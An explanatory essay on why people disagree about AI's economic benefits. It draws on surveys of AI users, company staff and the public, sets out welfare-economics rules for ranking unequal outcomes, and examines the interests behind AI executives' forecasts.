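People can benefit from AI at work and still fear losing their jobs to it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analyses interviews with 80,508 Claude users from December 2025. Those whose work had sped up most were more likely to say AI threatened their jobs than those with modest speedups. People whom AI had slowed down were worried too, including artists and writers who found it useless for their work but expected it to take their customers. People in the quarter of jobs where Claude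 does the largest share of the tasks mentioned a threat to their role three times as often as those in the lowest quarter.

Career stage also mattered. In about a quarter of the interviews, people indicated who was benefiting from AI's productivity gains. Among them, 80% of senior professionals said that they themselves benefited, compared with 60% of people early in their careers. Early-career people were also much more worried about losing their jobs. But the company used Claude to infer people's occupations, career stages and fears from what they happened to mention, and some of these inferences will be wrong.

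### Inside an AI company

Employees of an AI company have about as strong an interest in its success as any employees could. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), another study for Anthropic, compared the company's staff with the American public in August 2026. It used answers from 1,334 employees across all departments and 10,980 adults in an opt-in online panel. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean-language summary of the study, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

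Staff expected much more from AI by 2030 than the public did. Among staff, 91% thought it possible that AI would make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought this about their own jobs. The researchers also put each person's answers into the company's economic model, which gave median economic growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

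Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff therefore show no sign of believing, unlike the public, that automation is harmless to workers. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in how they think the labour market works.

The groups seem to predict different outcomes. They might also value the same outcome differently, but these questions didn't cover whether the result would be good.

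### Hope and fear in the same person

In longer conversations, most people express both hope and alarm about AI, though surveys that make them choose between benefit and harm can suggest two separate camps. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to put open questions to 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person. For instance, those who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

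Part of this comes from the interview's design. It asked people first what they wanted from AI and then how AI might develop in ways contrary to that, which invites them to mention both hopes and fears. Anthropic replies that the questions alone would have produced about the same overlap on every topic, but the overlap varied a good deal.

Of the five pairs of hopes and fears about AI that Anthropic studied, the link between hope and fear was weakest for money. Economic gains came up in 28% of interviews and economic displacement in 18%. The correlation between mentioning one and mentioning the other was 0.16, compared with an average of 0.25 across the five pairs, so people who mentioned the gains were only a little more likely than others to mention the losses. Among entrepreneurs, small-business owners and others who work for themselves, 47% described real economic benefits from AI, compared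 with 14% of employees of institutions. A shopkeeper who saves ten hours a week keeps the value of those hours, but when an employee saves time, the employer may get the benefit. Freelance artists and writers were in between, with 23% describing benefits and 17% describing precarity.

People in richer regions are often more wary of AI than people in poorer ones. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Anthropic's interviews showed a similar divide. About 24% of users in sub-Saharan Africa had a negative view of AI, compared with 36% in Western Europe, and the African users were also less concerned about jobs and the economy. People don't seem to judge AI by their country's likely share of the profits, since North Americans are among the more nervous even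 though most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

People may differ partly because they compare AI with different things. Someone who compares it with a good salaried job sees a threat, while someone who compares it with having no access to investors, specialists or decent teachers sees an opportunity. One entrepreneur in Cameroon, who had used AI to reach a professional level in several fields at once, called it "an equalizer". Anthropic also suggests that job displacement feels abstract where AI has not yet entered daily work. If so, the optimism could fade as AI spreads. Claude's users in poorer countries may also be less typical of their compatriots than its users in rich countries are.

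### Trust in AI companies

People can expect AI to be very useful and still doubt the companies that make it. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In February 2026, the public's figure was still about six in ten. In Anthropic's Public Record, which used a more demanding question, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest share for any institution on the list, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic paid for the survey, and the result is easier to believe because it is unfavorable to AI companies.

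Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked at one. That 21-point gap is much larger than the 8-point gap in their views of AI's effect on the country, so working for a company seems more closely linked to trusting companies than to expecting a good future.

Politics can also change how much people trust companies, even when their economic positions have hardly changed. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats distrusted companies equally. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in them, compared with 53% of Republicans.

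The heaviest AI users trusted AI companies more than the average American did, and were less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet in the Public Record survey, 74% of people who used AI daily both at work and at home wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of the public.

### Why do the groups differ?

One explanation is that people are hopeful about AI if they stand to gain from it. Self-interest explains well what people say about their own jobs, and why the self-employed are hopeful. It needn't involve any bias, because a well-paid analyst who expects AI to help her may be right. It takes experiments to tell whether interests also distort people's judgement. But self-interest explains answers to the general questions poorly. High earners were as gloomy as low earners about work overall, and Anthropic's staff connected automation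 with unemployment just as the public did.

Experts might instead be hopeful because they know more. Their optimism was selective, as one would expect from informed people. They were hardly more positive than the public about elections and much more pessimistic about some occupations. For example, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. But someone can know how a system works without knowing who will receive the income from it. The experts were less pessimistic than the public about total job losses, but that is a forecast about labour markets, on which a machine-learning researcher has no special authority. Better knowledge of today's systems can't explain much of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public either, since the two groups largely agreed about those systems.

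It is also possible that hopeful people choose to work on AI, while people who think it harmful stay away or leave. Researchers who distrust technology companies will probably prefer universities, and that preference could produce the whole 21-point gap in trust even if no employer changed anyone's mind. Heavy users are self-selected in a similar way. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users in the Public Record survey said they adopt new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Self-selection doesn't explain the income differences well, however, since hardly anyone earns less than $50,000 because of their opinions about AI.

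Finally, people may be generalizing from what AI has done for them. Of those who had tried a chatbot, 61% of Pew's experts found it extremely or very helpful, against 33% of the public. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, against 26% of American adults. But these experiences come from particular kinds of work, and a programmer's may not predict a nurse's. Experience also doesn't reliably make people hopeful. Young adults use AI more than older adults do and are more negative about its effects. The share of Americans using chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in early 2026 (the survey questions differed slightly), while the share who were more concerned than excited barely changed.

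The surveys can't establish how much each explanation contributes because they are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people at one time. Daily users, for example, worry less about losing their jobs. Using AI may have reassured them, or they may have started using it because it never frightened them. They may also have jobs that AI can help with but can't do well alone, which would both encourage use and reduce fear. Adjusting for income and education would remove some of this ambiguity, but not the part that comes from differences in temperament or job tasks. Pollsters often repeat a survey with new respondents, which shows how the average changes but not which people changed their minds.

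To separate the explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their position changed, for instance because they joined an AI company, started using AI at work or lost a job to it. If people became more hopeful only after joining an AI company, self-selection couldn't fully explain their hope. Pew is well placed to do some of this research because its panel members have agreed to answer surveys regularly. Giving some workers access to AI at random would also isolate the effect of using it.

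## How can the same facts be ranked as both progress and ruin?

Observers with nothing at stake in an AI future can still disagree about it if they use different rules for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In the 100-person society, ten owners go from 200 to 1,000, 35 professionals from 80 to 100, and 55 other workers from 40 to 30. Some rules that economists use rank this outcome far above life today, others rank it below, and one doesn't rank the two.

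### Totals, medians and unanimity

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's income:

total income = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ

Here *y*₁ is the first person's income and *n* is the number of people. The total rises from 7,000 to 15,150, and the mean rises from 70 to 151.5. Anyone who ranks outcomes this way assumes that a unit of income is worth the same no matter who gets it, so one more unit for an owner on 1,000 makes up for one less for a worker on 30.

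The median, the income of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from poorest to richest, falls from 40 to 30. People often use it to describe how ordinary households are doing, but someone who ranked outcomes by it alone would ignore what happens to almost everybody. The owners could receive ten times as much, or the poorest twenty people could lose everything, and the median would still be 30. In this society, ranking by the median also gives the same result as a selfish vote, because the AI outcome would lose that vote by 55 to 45.

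A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Applying this rule requires knowing who gains and who loses, but not comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Moving from today to the AI outcome isn't a Pareto improvement, because 55 people lose, and moving back wouldn't be one either, because 45 people would lose. The rule therefore ranks neither above the other. The same is true for almost any large change, because a single loser is enough to rule out a Pareto improvement.

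### Could the winners repay the losers?

As Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, explains, most twentieth-century economists gave up comparing one person's satisfaction with another's because nobody knew how to measure it. But they still wanted to judge policies that have losers. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is desirable if the winners could repay the losers in full and still come out ahead:

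sum of the winners' gains > sum of the losers' losses

The AI outcome passes easily. The owners together gain 8,000 and the professionals 700, while the workers lose 550. Repaying the workers in full would take about 6% of the winners' combined gain of 8,700. If the owners paid all of it, each would pay 55 and be left with 945.

The outcome passes the test whether or not the owners compensate the workers. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. He thought economists only had to show that the landowners could be compensated, and that whether to compensate them was a political question. The AI outcome becomes a Pareto improvement only if the owners compensate the workers, who are otherwise left with 30.

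Defenders of the test sometimes reply that a society makes many changes, so people who lose from one will gain from another. That is plausible if different people lose each time, but the same people could lose repeatedly if one technology keeps moving income from workers to owners.

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test. In a simple example, a worker and an owner care about two goods, gardens and household robots. Before AI, the worker has two gardens and the owner has one robot. AI brings the owner a second robot, but a data centre takes over one of the worker's gardens. Each would most like to have one garden and one robot.

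The move to AI passes the test because the owner could give the worker a robot. The worker would then have one of each, which is better than two gardens, and the owner would still have one robot, as before. The move back also passes. If the garden returned and the extra robot disappeared, the worker could give the owner a garden. The owner would then have one of each, which is better than two robots, and the worker would still have one garden, as after AI. By this test, each situation is better than the other.

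Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson thought this was still too weak. He held that the new situation is better only if, for every division of the old goods, some division of the new ones would leave everybody better off.

No such reversal can occur in the 100-person society because income is the only good in it. With one good, a change passes the compensation test exactly when the total rises, so the test adds nothing to the first rule. Reversals become possible when relative prices change, and AI could change them a great deal, for instance by making software cheap while land stays scarce. According to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used these reversals to question cost-benefit analysis as a whole. Feldman concludes that the tests disappoint theorists and that people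 who have to advise on real policies must hope prices don't shift too much.

Lozada (2021) argues that a change can pass Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off, because the test depends on how people *could* divide the goods. If an economy produces more of everything but distributes it very badly, the change still passes, since a better division is possible.

### Giving more weight to the poor

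A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's levels of well-being into one ranking of outcomes. Economists who use one compare well-being between people, which Kaldor and Hicks tried to avoid. A common version adds up well-being instead of income, and assumes that an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of someone who already has a lot.

If well-being is the natural logarithm of income, doubling anyone's income improves their life by the same amount. On that assumption, each worker loses 0.29 units of well-being, each professional gains 0.22 and each owner gains 1.61. In total, the workers lose 15.8 units, the professionals gain 7.8 and the owners gain 16.1. The AI outcome is still better, but its advantage is much smaller than when measured by total income. The owners gain more than fourteen times as much money as the workers lose, but only about as much well-being.

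The economist Anthony Atkinson generalized this approach in 1970. His measure is the equally distributed equivalent income, which is the income that would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Its great value, according to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), is that it rests on explicit value judgements. The main one is a number called inequality aversion, *ε*, which sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone who has less:

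equivalent income = [(*y*₁^(1−*ε*) + … + *y*ₙ^(1−*ε*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*ε*))

When *ε* is 0, the formula gives the mean. When *ε* is 1, it doesn't work as written, so the geometric mean, which corresponds to the logarithms above, replaces it. The last column of the table shows the same AI future with the owners repaying the workers.

| Inequality aversion | Today | After AI | After AI, with repayment |
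|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 151.5 | 151.5 |
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 93.6 | not calculated |
| 1 | 59.9 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| 1.2 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 69.8 |
| 1.25 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 45.6 | 57.6 |

With an inequality aversion of 1, today's society is as good as one in which everybody has an income of 59.9, and the AI outcome is as good as one in which everybody has 64.9. The AI outcome's mean income is 151.5, so inequality cancels about 57% of it, compared with about 14% today. The AI outcome becomes worse than today's society when inequality aversion rises above about 1.21, and at 2 it is clearly worse.

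This threshold depends on the forecast as well as on values. If the workers' wages fell to 35 instead of 30, the AI outcome would remain better up to an inequality aversion of about 1.7. Two people can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree slightly about fairness or about how far wages will fall.

The measure also behaves awkwardly once inequality aversion reaches 1, because a single person with no income then brings the whole society's equivalent income to zero.

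### How averse to inequality should an observer be?

One way to judge a value of *ε* is to imagine carrying money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket. The technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) work this out for two people, one with twice the other's income. If inequality aversion is 1, the transfer is worthwhile if less than half the money leaks out. The limit rises to about 58% at 1.25, 65% at 1.5, and 75% at 2. In the AI outcome, an owner has 33 times a worker's income, so even with an aversion of 1, a small transfer is worthwhile unless about 97% of it leaks out.

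Researchers have also estimated the number from behaviour. The annexes report about 1.5 from how steeply British taxes rise with income, about 1.3 from how life satisfaction rises with income, and 2.19 from how much insurance people buy. These methods measure different things. Buying insurance shows how much people dislike risk to themselves, which may differ from how much they dislike inequality between other people. Tax rates reflect lobbying and administrative limits as well as ideas about fairness. In a survey of economists, the median estimate was 1 and the mean was 1.35. In another survey, the median among philosophers was 1.25.

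*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, puts the plausible range at 1 to 1.5. The threshold of 1.21 falls inside that range, so observers with reasonable values could disagree about the AI outcome.

The British government's guidance contains numbers on both sides of the threshold. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses 1.0 for costs and benefits at different dates, while *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, uses 1.3 for comparing richer and poorer groups. In Atkinson's formula, 1.0 makes the AI outcome better than today and 1.3 makes it worse (57.7 falls to 56.1). The guidance isn't contradictory, because the two numbers serve different purposes, but Freeman and Groom recommended using 1.25 for both. At 1.25, the AI outcome is only about 1% worse than today.

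Officials don't usually apply Atkinson's formula directly. They multiply each group's gain or loss by a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

When the weights are based on today's incomes, a unit gained or lost counts as 1 for a worker, 0.41 for a professional and 0.12 for an owner. The workers' loss then counts as 550, the professionals' gain as 284 and the owners' gain as 987. This makes the AI outcome better by about 720, even though it is worse under Atkinson's formula with the same parameter of 1.3.

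The shortcut goes wrong because the owners' gain is so large. A weight of 0.12 is right for an owner's first extra unit, when the owner has 200, but by the time the owner has nearly 1,000, another unit should count as only about 0.015. Adjusting the weights as incomes change cuts the owners' gain from 987 to 315, reduces the professionals' gain to 245 and raises the workers' loss to 661. Losses then exceed gains by about 100, so the outcome fails. Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit welfare analysis for the largest projects, and an AI boom that multiplied some incomes by five would call for one.

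The Green Book also requires officials to present weighted results alongside unweighted ones. In the AI example, a minister would see a gain of 8,150 next to a much smaller gain or a loss, and could tell how much the weights changed the result.

### Priority to the worst off

Under the maximin rule, which people associate with the philosopher John Rawls, one outcome is better than another if its worst-off person has more:

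social welfare = the lowest of *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ

Maximin ranks outcomes by their lowest income, so the AI outcome is worse than today because the lowest income falls from 40 to 30. Maximin is the limit of Atkinson's measure as inequality aversion increases, and it has extreme consequences. A future in which everyone had 41 would rank above today, although total income would fall from 7,000 to 4,100. The AI future with repayment would only tie with today, because the workers would have 40 in both. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, and would rank the AI future with repayment above today because the professionals would have more.

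Prioritarians take a less extreme position. They give extra weight to the well-being of people whose lives are going worse, without ignoring everybody else:

social welfare = *g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂) + … + *g*(*u*ₙ)

Here *u*₁ is the first person's well-being, and *g* is a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases. A utilitarian would add up the *u*'s directly. Both the utilitarian and the prioritarian can give a poor worker's extra unit of income more weight than an owner's. The utilitarian does so only because the money improves the worker's life more, while the prioritarian also thinks an equal improvement matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

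This difference can change which situation someone prefers. Suppose the utilitarian and the prioritarian both think that well-being is the logarithm of income. The utilitarian then has an overall inequality aversion of 1 and prefers the AI outcome. If the prioritarian's extra concern adds 0.25, for a total of 1.25, the prioritarian prefers today. They agree on how well all hundred lives go in both situations, so no further evidence about incomes or happiness would settle their dispute.

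### Better than what?

A gain or loss also depends on the baseline. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* estimates how a British budget affects households by comparing them with a hypothetical year in which the government didn't introduce the policies, rather than with the previous year.

The next table compares the same AI outcome with four baselines. In the shrinking economy, everyone's income halves. In the last row, everyone keeps what they have today and gets an equal share of AI's net gain, which is 81.5 each.

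| AI outcome compared with … | Each owner | Each professional | Each other worker | People who gain | People who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| life today | +800 | +20 | −10 | 45 | 55 |
| a shrinking economy without AI | +900 | +60 | +10 | 100 | 0 |
| the same AI, with repayment | +55 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 55 |
| the same AI, with equal gains | +718.5 | −61.5 | −91.5 | 10 | 90 |

The AI outcome is a Pareto improvement over the shrinking economy, but it leaves nine people in ten worse off than equal gains would. A technology executive who compares it with economic decline and a trade unionist who compares it with what the owners could have shared might both describe their comparisons accurately.

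Atkinson's measure scores each outcome separately, so changing the baseline doesn't change how it ranks them. With an inequality aversion of 1, the AI outcome scores 64.9, which is better than today (59.9) and worse than the version with repayment (75.6). With an aversion of 2, it is worse than both. A supporter who calls it progress and a critic who calls it a missed opportunity can therefore agree on the whole ranking, at least if their aversion is about 1, and disagree only about which comparison matters.

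The best baseline depends on the question. Whether AI itself harmed the workers depends on what would have happened without it, while how well a government handled AI depends on what else it could have done. But the version with repayment is relevant only if somebody could bring it about, and taxing the owners might reduce the investment that produces the gains. Assuming that the full 15,150 would still be there to share is also a forecast.

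Baselines also affect how people feel. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people generally mind a loss more than they welcome a gain of the same size. If a worker who had 40 and someone who expected 20 both end up with 30, the first may therefore resent it more than the second enjoys it.

### When other people's gains become a loss

So far, we have assumed that each person's well-being depends only on their own income. The economist Fred Hirsch questioned this in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Some goods, which he called positional goods, are valuable because few people can have them, such as a house on a quiet beach or a place at the most selective school. Growth can give everyone a washing machine but not a place at that school. The economist Robert Frank later stressed that people compete harder over some goods than others. They may care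 a lot about having a bigger house than their neighbours but much less about having a longer holiday. When the rich build bigger houses, the people just below them may also spend more to keep up, and so on down the income scale.

Land prices are one way this could affect the professionals. Suppose the society has a fixed amount of desirable land, and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it. Total income rises by 116%, so the price of land rises by the same percentage. A professional's income rises by only 25%, which buys about 42% less land than before. Someone whose income stayed at 80 could afford 54% less. The example's incomes are already adjusted for price changes, but an adjustment based on a single average can miss such a loss if other goods get cheaper while land gets more expensive.

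Other people's incomes can also matter through comparison, even when nobody is bidding for the same house. A simple way to represent this is:

well-being = log(own income) − *a* × log(mean income)

When *a* is 0, people care only about their own income, and when it is 1, they care only about how that income compares with the mean. Despite their raise, the professionals are worse off than today once *a* exceeds about 0.29. Average well-being across the society falls once *a* exceeds about 0.1, so even a weak concern for relative income reverses the earlier verdict.

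These numbers are based on the assumption that people compare their incomes with the mean, which the owners' incomes raise. If the professionals compare themselves with the other workers instead, they have even more reason to be pleased, because their income goes from twice a worker's to more than three times a worker's.

Concern about relative income also raises the cost of compensating the losers. With *a* at 0.3, a worker would need an income of about 50, not 40, to be as well off as before, which the owners could still easily afford. But if *a* were 1, the winners could only just compensate everyone without becoming worse off themselves. Each person would have 2.16 times their old income but the same relative position, so nobody would be better off than today.

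### Does growth make people happier?

The best-known evidence for a high *a* is a pattern that the economist Richard Easterlin first reported in 1974. At any one time, richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones, but happiness doesn't trend upward as incomes grow over time (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025, *The Easterlin Paradox*). Easterlin's explanation, quoted by econlife (2025), was that "because of social comparison, people fail to enjoy improvement in income". The formula also gives no rise in happiness when *a* is 1 and everyone's income grows at the same rate.

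The first evidence over time came only from the United States. In 2008, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers made the main challenge to the paradox. They used data from more countries to argue that happiness does rise with economic growth. Easterlin and his colleagues replied in 2010 with data from 37 countries. They distinguish long-run trends from short-run fluctuations, because happiness may fall in a recession and recover afterwards without rising over several decades. Easterlin and O'Connor think it is a mistake to cite such fluctuations, or differences between rich and poor at one time, as evidence against the paradox.

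The answer seems to depend on how rich a country already is. Ekaterina Oparina and her co-authors found that income raises happiness in low-income countries, both at a given point in time and over time, but their result for middle-income countries was mixed. The Economics Observatory reports no significant correlation between income growth and growth in happiness in high-income countries from 2009 to 2019. A decade is short for judging long-run trends, but the pattern suggests that AI-driven growth, if it reached poor countries, would raise happiness more there than in rich ones.

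The flat trend might also come from how people answer surveys. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* examines whether well-being has risen while people have become stricter in reporting it, so that a life they would once have rated 8 out of 10 now gets a 7. It proposes to test this with five major life events. If each point on the scale now stands for a larger change in well-being, each event should move reported happiness by less than it used to.

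Even if the flat trend is real, comparison with others isn't the only possible cause. People may also get used to a higher income and raise their expectations. If the professionals only get used to having 100, their pleasure in the raise fades and they end up about as happy as they were on 80. If they keep comparing themselves with owners on 1,000, they can end up less happy than they were on 80.

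## Whose interests do forecasts of AI's benefits serve?

To rank the 100-person society against life today, someone has to supply the incomes. In the real world, such figures come from forecasts. People who run or finance AI companies write many of the most widely read ones, and they gain if others believe them. They may still be right, and some of them have predicted AI's capabilities better than the public has. But there is much less evidence of how well they predict who will benefit.

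### How a promise becomes a plan

A forecast about a technology can help to bring about what it describes. The sociologist Harro van Lente traced this process in *Promising Technology* (1993). When an engineer or a company makes a credible promise about what a technology will be able to do, investors put up money, researchers move into the field and governments accommodate the technology. The promise then becomes a requirement, because people who took the money have to work towards the result, and rivals who never believed in it have to keep up in case it arrives. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente brought such studies together and argued that expectations help to cause innovation by attracting investment and coordinating people who may never meet.

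Moore's law is a standard example of a forecast that came true partly because people worked to meet it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers planned around the forecast, drew up joint roadmaps of what had to be ready by when, and had thousands of engineers working to meet it.

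Promises of shared benefits can also influence how public money is spent. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites a US commission on AI and national security chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. In 2020 the commission recommended that the government fund national AI research infrastructure to "democratize" access to AI research. Leach objects that the money would go to the kind of research the industry already wanted, while the public heard that it was for everyone.

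Visions of technology also include ideas about what a good society is. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim showed this in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented nuclear power as a dangerous technology that the state would keep under control, while South Korean officials presented it as a route to national development. Jasanoff and Kim called such visions "sociotechnical imaginaries", meaning "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that shape a country's technological projects. A critic can dispute who belongs to an imaginary's "we" even if all its technical predictions are sound.

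### Five questions for a forecaster

A reader can put the same questions to any forecast of AI's benefits:

1. What does the forecaster measure? It could be output, prices, health, income or access to AI itself.
2. Whose lives does the average cover?
3. What does the forecaster compare the outcome with?
4. Who bears the costs of the transition?
5. What does the forecaster gain if people believe the forecast?

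Four well-known essays make good test cases. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote *Moore's Law for Everything* in March 2021 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm backed OpenAI early, wrote *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* around the same time. All four address distribution, but some offer a detailed plan for it and others give it a sentence or two.

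### Measures and averages

The 2021 essay is the most explicit. Altman (2021) warned that as power shifts from labour to capital, "most people will end up worse off than they are today" unless policy changes. His default forecast therefore resembled the 100-person society. His remedy was an American Equity Fund, which would each year collect 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in cash. He put US companies at $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in a decade, and took off 15% for the effect of the tax:

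annual payment = 2.5% × 85% × $160 trillion ÷ 250 million adults ≈ $13,600

Altman rounded this to about $13,500, which would replace roughly a quarter of a lost $50,000 salary. He expected falling prices to make up much of the difference, and asked readers to imagine everything, including housing, halving in price every two years. After ten years, prices would be a thirty-second of their original level. But his example of cheap housing is a robot-built house "on land you already own", and he expected land to double in value. Renters' homes would be cheaper to build, but the land under them would be more expensive.

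Four years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman promised that "we'll all get better stuff" but proposed neither a fund nor a tax. He did want society to distribute access to superintelligence, which he wrote should become cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country" once researchers have made it safe. Access to a tool differs from a share of the income it produces. If a bookkeeper and her clients can all use a free superintelligence, the clients may no longer have a reason to pay her.

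Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* focuses mostly on health and devotes a section to whether poor countries will share the gains. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world. He puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $75,000 in the United States.

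If populations stayed constant, economic growth of 20% a year for ten years would raise the average African income from $2,000 to about $12,400. If the United States grew by 10% a year over the same period, average income there would rise from $75,000 to about $194,500. The average African income would rise quickly relative to the American one, from one thirty-seventh of it to one sixteenth, but the gap in dollars would grow from $73,000 to about $182,000. Both descriptions would be accurate, but the first makes the outcome sound much better.

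In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, published by Khosla Ventures, Khosla calculates that 5% growth for fifty years would raise output per person to about $1 million. He writes that society should aim for median income to rise along with this average, but he expects the present system to produce both abundance and growing inequality if nobody intervenes.

Khosla also warns that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, could fall even as people consume more, because prices would be collapsing. According to Fortune, Altman has similarly predicted a "forever deflationary world". They may be right, since GDP counts a free medical consultation as nothing. But a forecaster who predicts great prosperity and rejects the usual measure in advance should name another, or nobody can tell whether the forecast failed. Amodei's growth forecasts, by contrast, are easy to check.

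### Compared with what, and for how long?

All three writers choose baselines that make their forecasts look good. Altman imagines how a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would see modern jobs, and Khosla promises a standard of living that "kings and popes" could only have dreamed of. Almost any future with antibiotics would compare well with the distant past. Amodei mostly compares his future with the world today. He wants one where "everyone is better off", and Khosla promises the same relative to a world without AI, if society handles the change correctly. Both describe a Pareto improvement, which would not occur if even one person lost out and was not compensated.

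The writers also describe AI as unavoidable. Altman's 2021 essay calls the revolution "unstoppable", Amodei thinks the basic development of the technology seems inevitable, and Khosla writes that the genie isn't going back into the bottle. Industry figures often use this to argue against slowing AI down. They put less stress on another consequence, which is that if AI is coming whatever anyone does, its owners can't take credit for rescuing everyone from a future without it. The remaining comparison is between different ways of sharing the same AI, where the owners have the most to give up.

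Forecasts of AI's benefits pay less attention to the transition than to the eventual result. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman mentions "whole classes of jobs going away" in a sentence that moves straight on to how much richer the world will be. By 2026, Fortune was quoting him as expecting "a painful adjustment" over the next few years. Khosla estimates that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs within 25 years, and admits that a transition of 10 to 25 years "could be very messy". A 45-year-old who lost her job at the start would be between 55 and 70 by the end. Khosla compares this transition to the American workforce's move out of farming, but acknowledges that the move took three generations and that he expects AI to move much faster.

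Amodei's account has changed the most. In 2024 he thought people would keep an economic role for some time because they would still do the parts of each job that AI did badly. In the longer run he thought the present economy would stop making sense, and he said his discussion of this was short because of "a lack of clear answers". *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses the subject at greater length and more pessimistically. In it he repeats a warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he expects personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars.

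Amodei's 2024 and 2026 essays both mention an "underclass". In the first, it consists of people who refuse to use AI and fall behind. In the second, it consists of people whom AI outperforms, and who may not find other work even if they are willing to use AI. People in the second group are much harder to blame for their situation, and Amodei accordingly calls for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies.

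### What belief would bring

Amodei pre-empted questions about his own interests in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists. He added that spending too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for praising what one already owns, is bad for the soul. By August 2026, his company, Anthropic, was preparing a stock-market listing that its backers expected to value it at $2 trillion. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, points out that this valuation depended almost entirely on what the technology would do in future.

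A forecaster's interests go beyond personal shareholdings. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, but the company still needed investors, engineers and tolerant lawmakers. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* shares much of his enthusiasm for growth and calls him "hardly a disinterested observer", but treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is less generous, describing many of Altman's statements as "hustles" or "pitches" and summing up the essay as the view that AI is all upside. That summary is unfair, because the essay mentions lost jobs, though only briefly, and the danger of AI systems that pursue the wrong aims.

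Khosla's essay puts deployment before redistribution. He wants AI deployed rapidly now and warns that slowing it down with regulation would risk losing to China, so the government should "not aggressively regulate AI". He wants redistribution to come later, after careful debate, and cautions against premature action on a national scale. Investors would get what they need at the start, while displaced workers would have to trust a future legislature to help them. Khosla expects it to act because he thinks abundance will "create a generosity and greater willingness to redistribute". Amodei's experience suggests otherwise. He wrote in 2026 that there was so much money to be made from AI that even the simplest safeguards were struggling to overcome political obstacles.

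### What senators heard

Altman and Amodei both testified at "Oversight of AI", a series of six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach went through 15 hours of the testimony and grouped passages by theme. Industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators then took up: AI has tremendous potential benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. According to Leach, speakers largely treated the benefits as "a universal, social good" and didn't examine whether a small group might receive most of them.

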